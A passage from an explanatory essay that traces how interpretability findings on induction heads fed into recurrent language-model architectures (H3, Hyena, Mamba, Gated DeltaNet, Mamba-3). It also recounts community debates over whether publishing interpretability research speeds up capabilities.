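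Participants also disagreed about how much interpretability had done for alignment so far. The critic knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, activation additions. Others mentioned inference-time intervention, a similar method that works out what to add from many examples, whereas activation additions use a single pair. One participant recalled that research on a model trained on the board game Othello had inspired inference-time intervention. Another suggested methods that find where a model stores facts and then edit them. The critic still thought that more people had tried to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, but nobody gave a count.

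Another commenter feared that studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it, would help others build models with more of it. The same commenter thought that mechanistic interpretability had achieved little and that other techniques could replace it. Someone replied that the same doubts should apply to its effect on capabilities, and asked what it would add to the study of situational awareness when researchers could test a model's behaviour directly. The commenter supposed that it could provide inspiration, as it had for H3 and Hyena.

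A theory that is partly wrong can still inspire a useful architecture. A team that borrows an idea can train a model and see whether its perplexity falls. H3 worked even though later experiments weakened the claim about in-context learning that had motivated its tests. But someone who uses interpretability to decide whether a model is safe needs the explanation to be right. The field could therefore be too unreliable for safety and still help people design architectures.

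### What secrecy would cost

Nanda thought these worries mattered less than building an open field. He thought interpretability was reasonably far from being dangerous and still needed a great deal of work, and that barriers to sharing would be "toxic" to a young academic discipline. He also wanted to see capabilities researchers move into the field, since he saw no clear reason they would advance capabilities more there than in their current work. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne made a similar point about academics, who will publish something either way.

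Nanda thought researchers should deal with risk mainly when choosing what to study. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects on capabilities that concerned him. He thought indirect effects, such as a discovery that someone later builds on, were too hard to trace to be worth worrying about. H3 does not fit this distinction neatly, because Anthropic's paper affected it only through another team's choices.

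In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor came to the opposite conclusion about the same research. He admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, the series that includes the 2021 and 2022 papers Fu's team cited, but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". He argued that papers that excite people about interpretability also excite people who want better architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops.

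When someone asked how researchers could keep findings within a trusted group across several organisations, Payor said he mostly meant a single research group, for lack of a better idea. He wondered about a site where people could choose their readers, perhaps with legal promises not to use the work for capabilities, but he could not picture it working. Soares's proposed network would have to solve the same problem.

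In a comment on Soares's post, 1a3orn argued that supporters of secrecy had the wrong kind of progress in mind. If one big insight would solve interpretability, a closed group might find it without losing much by working in secret. But if the field needs good software tools, it needs thousands of users to report faults and make small improvements, as they have done for the programming libraries behind modern AI. 1a3orn accepted that such tools would probably speed up capabilities. Having them still seemed better to 1a3orn than not having them, even if capabilities were six months further ahead after five years, provided everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

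The six months were an illustration, and the argument depends on people using the tools to understand the models they build. One reply was that a developer could build a powerful system from well-understood parts and still not understand the whole. The H3 case also has little bearing on tools, because Stanford took ideas from Anthropic. A private group can withhold an idea more easily than it can develop software without outside users.

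### Was Anthropic's team under pressure?

Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post also debated Anthropic's motives. One argued that researchers who have decided not to work specifically on advancing capabilities probably need not worry much about spillover. Another objected that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no such commitment. A third disputed this, citing a statement by Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research. The second commenter read the statement more narrowly, to mean that Anthropic sought capability advances not for their own sake but for benefits such as insight into safety or a stronger competitive position.

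The objector thought much could be inferred about the interpretability team from the company's aims, and guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities. Another participant doubted that managers set capabilities goals for the team, and expected the company to influence it mainly through hiring and culture. The objector then described a milder pressure on researchers to impress the people around them, who at Anthropic would be most excited by work that improved models. This was probably not the main pressure on the team, though. A third participant thought the team would be delighted to make neural networks much better understood without making them smarter, but that a possible capabilities edge helped justify the company's support.

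None of them offered evidence from inside Anthropic. H3 is not such evidence either, because the people who turned the findings into an architecture worked elsewhere.

Olah had already written in comments on LessWrong that Anthropic pursued mechanistic interpretability as a high-risk bet for scenarios in which safety is very difficult. In such scenarios, simple safety methods might appear to work and then fail, and interpretability could help researchers recognise the danger and convince others of it.

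Olah wrote that Anthropic did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe, and he did not name any paper that had gone through the review.

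## What became of H3's ideas, from Hyena and Mamba to the models of 2026

In 2023 Chan doubted that architectures like H3 would ever matter to the best models. By 2026 large open-weight models contained some of H3's ideas, though researchers had replaced most of the original layer. A small group of people did much of that work. Dan Fu and Tri Dao, who had led the H3 project, helped write the Hyena paper, and Dao then designed Mamba with Albert Gu, first author of the S4 paper.

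### Hyena and harder recall tests

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) keeps H3's alternation of gates and long filters but lets a layer repeat it any number of times. H3 has two rounds and GSS has one. Hyena also replaces the SSM with a small neural network that outputs the filter's strength at each position in the text, so the filter can take many more shapes. It applies a short convolution to queries, keys and values, whereas H3 shifted only the keys.

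The team chose this design using toy tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cited both Anthropic papers. The acknowledgments in the conference version do not include the line about interpretability that Wache quoted.

Poli and colleagues made associative recall harder mainly by lengthening the texts. With 30 symbols and texts of 30,000 tokens, Hyena got 100% right, H3 8.4%, and a transformer 32.4%. Attention can solve the task in principle, so some of these scores probably reflect how well training went.

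On real text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters and no attention used about a fifth less training compute than a transformer of the same size and reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with the transformer's 9.1. The models also ranked in the same order on the Pile as on the toy tasks, which is some support for using toy tasks to choose architectures.

### How Mamba chooses what to remember

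H3 and Hyena apply the same long filters whatever the text contains. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) considered this the main weakness of such models and illustrated it with two toy tasks. One was the induction head task, for which they cited Olsson and colleagues. The other was selective copying, in which a model must repeat certain tokens and skip the filler scattered between them. A fixed filter can learn to look back a set distance, such as ten tokens, so it cannot reliably find the last relevant token when that distance varies with the text.

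Their remedy, selection, lets each token change the layer's parameters. In the simplest case the state is a single number $h$:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

The model computes the gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input $x_t$. Suppose the state holds 2:

1. A filler token arrives and the model sets the gate to 0. The state stays at 2, however many filler tokens follow.
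2. A token with the value 7 arrives and the model sets the gate to 1. The state drops the 2 and becomes 7.
3. If the model had set the gate to 0.5, the state would have become 4.5, a blend of old and new.

S4D's equivalent of the gate is the same for every token, so filler tokens enter the state as easily as any others. A full Mamba layer has many gates, and the current token also affects what the layer writes to the state and what it reads from it.

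Because selection changes Mamba's rule at every token, developers cannot unroll the rule into the one long filter that FlashConv sped up. Gu and Dao instead wrote code that combines the steps in parallel and keeps the state in the chip's fast memory. Mamba therefore did not use FlashConv, which was a large part of the H3 project.

The block around the SSM did come from H3. Gu and Dao merged H3's block with the transformer's MLP layer, replaced one of H3's two gates with an ordinary activation function, and kept the short convolution. They also tested each block with and without selection:

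| Perplexity at about 350 million parameters | Fixed SSM (S4) | Selective SSM |
|---|---|---|
| H3 block | 10.30 | 8.95 |
| Mamba block | 10.54 | 8.69 |

Adding selection to the H3 block improved perplexity by 1.35 points, while switching from H3's block to Mamba's changed it by less than 0.3 either way. Nearly all of Mamba's advantage over H3 therefore came from selection. The case for selection did not depend on induction heads. Gu and Dao showed that the equation above is the gate of older recurrent networks. Selective copying exposes the same weakness as the induction task, and other researchers had used it in 2019 under another name.

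Mamba scored 99.8% on selective copying, compared with 57.0% for H3 and 30.1% for Hyena. On the induction task, Gu and Dao trained Mamba on texts of 256 tokens, and its accuracy was still perfect at over a million. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice its training length. H3 and Hyena performed about equally well on this task, contrary to the ranking in the Hyena paper.

Mamba was also the first model without attention to match transformers built with a strong, modern recipe on language, in tests of models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of common benchmarks. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at that size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba generated text up to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

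### Chan's second thoughts

Chan partly changed his mind after reading the Mamba paper in March 2024. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability had concrete capability externalities. He and Nanda had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the best models, and he now thought that argument was "substantially weaker".

He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. People had studied how models perform toy tasks long before, and Gu and Dao had used neither Anthropic's measure of induction nor its test on repeated random tokens. He was not very sure of this, and he said he didn't know whether Mamba was a big deal.

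One reply called Mamba's million-token result misleading because the task requires the model to remember only one token. Mamba's state has a fixed size, so if a text consists of a random passage followed by an exact copy, Mamba will fail to predict the copy once the passage is long enough. A transformer keeps every token and doesn't have this limit. Another commenter expected recurrent layers to work well when combined with even small windows of attention, which would make Mamba's performance on its own less important. Companies later built models that combined recurrent layers with attention.

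Another commenter objected to the argument about credit, saying they could imagine state space models reaching the same point without interpretability and noting that "inspired by" doesn't measure influence. The commenter thought simpler kinds of interpretability had helped more directly, and mentioned attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. A model that keeps them in memory can discard most of the older text and still write fluently. The observation certainly led to an improvement more directly here than with H3. But much of this work was intended to make models faster from the start, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of safety research.

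The same disagreement came up in a later LessWrong discussion, where someone offered Hyena as an example to the commenter who saw no "major counterfactual contribution". The commenter had not looked at it closely and expected papers on more efficient attention to be bad until proven otherwise, a view that now looks mistaken. Another participant was willing to bet that Olah's work had improved capabilities by shaping how many people think about deep learning, much as a good linear algebra textbook helps researchers without leading to any one result. The first commenter replied that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere. Neither had a way to measure the influence of Olah's work.

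Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models", citing H3 and Based, a later Stanford model. That is a stronger claim than Fu and colleagues made when they said such research had informed their design. Potts also counted informal studies of attention as interpretability, a definition so broad that much of ordinary engineering would qualify. He was defending the field and meant these gains as a point in its favour, but he said he still had no success story on safety.

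### Which part does the work of an induction head?

Potts also worked with Aryaman Arora and others to look inside these models and see how they recall things. They used a much harder version of associative recall than the one Fu's team had designed H3 to pass. The vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values, and each text listed 32 pairs, followed by a query about one of them. The team trained two-layer models of several widths on about 100,000 examples.

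They then tested each model as they had tested transformers, by corrupting a key and restoring the internal state at one position at a time. If restoring the state at the value recovers the correct answer, that points to an induction circuit, while recovery at the query means the first layer has already looked up the answer.

| Model | Best probability given to the right answer | Position where restoring the state worked |
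|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | Value |
| Based | 98.9% | Value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Query |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | Query |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Query |
| H3 | 1.8% | None (did not learn the task) |

H3 had scored 99.8% on its own recall task, which had 10 symbols. The hand-built solution for that task gave every key its own head. That would not work with thousands of symbols and a model at most 256 numbers wide, and training produced nothing better. Passing the test showed that H3 could do recall, but the test was too small to show how much it could recall.

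Mamba's success depended on its short convolution, which normally covers four tokens. When Arora and colleagues shortened it, Mamba still learned the task with two tokens but failed with one, where the filter covers only the current token. In most of the models that learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried information about a key forward to the *next* key. In "A 2 C 3", a four-token filter at "C" covers both "A" and "2", so the SSM can receive the pair together. The next key is an odd place to store this information, but the convolution does the same job as the earlier head of an induction circuit. Arora and colleagues also cited Anthropic's smeared-key experiment as earlier evidence that short convolutions matter.

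A short convolution is not enough, however. Hyena has one and did poorly, and H3's shift SSM is a kind of short convolution too. Mamba also doesn't always need its convolution. In a second task, the distance between key and value varied, as it can in sentences like "John decided to have chicken", where "John" is the key and "chicken" is the value. Mamba without its convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% on this task, and it had learned a two-layer circuit like a transformer's. Ordinary language is closer to this second task, so the simple recall test probably exaggerates how much Mamba needs the convolution.

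In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) worked out by hand how a single layer could solve recall. Their solution for Mamba-2, a simplified successor to Mamba, uses the same trick as H3 and smeared keys. A short convolution shifts the keys by one token, so the layer can store each value with the key before it. They also proved that a Mamba layer *without* selection can solve the task using only its convolution, its gate and a fixed memory, which is H3's basic recipe, but it needs a much wider model. If the number of keys doubles, the width it needs roughly doubles, while Mamba-2's grows by only a fixed amount. Trained models succeeded and failed at about the sizes the theory predicted.

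### Hybrid models in 2026

By 2026 several companies had put layers of this kind into large models, nearly always alongside attention. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) cited reports from the Kimi, NVIDIA, Tencent and Qwen teams as evidence that large hybrid models could match pure transformers while being much more efficient. It still described transformers as the industry standard.

Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has three layers of a design called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A one-to-one ratio wasted memory, and a seven-to-one ratio hurt recall. Three teams arrived at the three-to-one ratio independently. With it, stored keys and values take up about a quarter of the memory they need in a pure transformer.

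Attention makes up a larger share of the layers in Qwen3.5 than in H3's hybrids, where Fu's team kept it in only two of 12 or 24 layers. Qwen3.5's other layers need less computation but still do not handle recall well enough by themselves, which is the problem H3 was designed to solve. The model depends on them too. Removing them multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, and removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because the first change removes three times as many layers, and either change ruins the model.

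Gated DeltaNet's memory works differently from H3's. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) sets out the basic DeltaNet rule, which can be rearranged as:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is the memory, and $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what it currently returns for the key $k_t$. The layer subtracts this from the new value $v_t$ and writes the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$, to the memory. If a text paired "a" with 2 and later with 5, H3's running total would return 7 for "a". DeltaNet, with $\beta_t$ at 1, would replace the 2 with 5.

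Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that makes the whole memory fade at a rate that depends on the current token. Kimi Delta Attention, from the team behind the Kimi models, lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. None of this comes from H3. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) traces Gated DeltaNet to gated linear attention and to DeltaNet, whose central rule dates from 2021, before Anthropic's induction-heads paper. Gated DeltaNet has since become a common reference point, and *HydraHead* (2026) chose it for experiments because large commercial hybrids already used it.

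Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the full architecture of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain recurrent layers or short convolutions.

### Is the short convolution still needed?

The clearest remnant of H3 in these models is the short convolution. The standard version of Gated DeltaNet applies one to queries, keys and values, so Qwen3.5 presumably has it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a proposed successor, keeps it. But H3 shifted only its keys. Google's automated search had found a convolution on all three for Primer in 2021, so today's form is at least as close to Primer's as to H3's.

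The convolution may also matter less in a hybrid. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* tested Gated DeltaNet hybrids with and without it. The convolution slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text throughout training. It also helped on long texts at first, but that advantage disappeared with enough training, perhaps because attention layers can form induction circuits of their own.

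Mamba-3 can do without the separate convolution altogether. Lahoti and colleagues changed the rule for updating the state so that each step also takes in the previous token's input:

$$S_t = a_t\,S_{t-1} + b_t\,v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^{\top} + c_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S$, $k$ and $v$ are the memory, key and value, as in the DeltaNet rule, and the model computes the weights $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current token. The last two terms amount to a convolution of length two. H3 uses its convolution to join the previous token's key to the current token's value, whereas Mamba-3 keeps each key with the value from the same token. Any pairing of neighbouring tokens in Mamba-3 therefore has to happen elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier layer.

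Mamba-3 has no short convolution, which many researchers had thought recurrent language models needed. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 0.6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet on average across language benchmarks, and a version that does more computation per token scored 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet.
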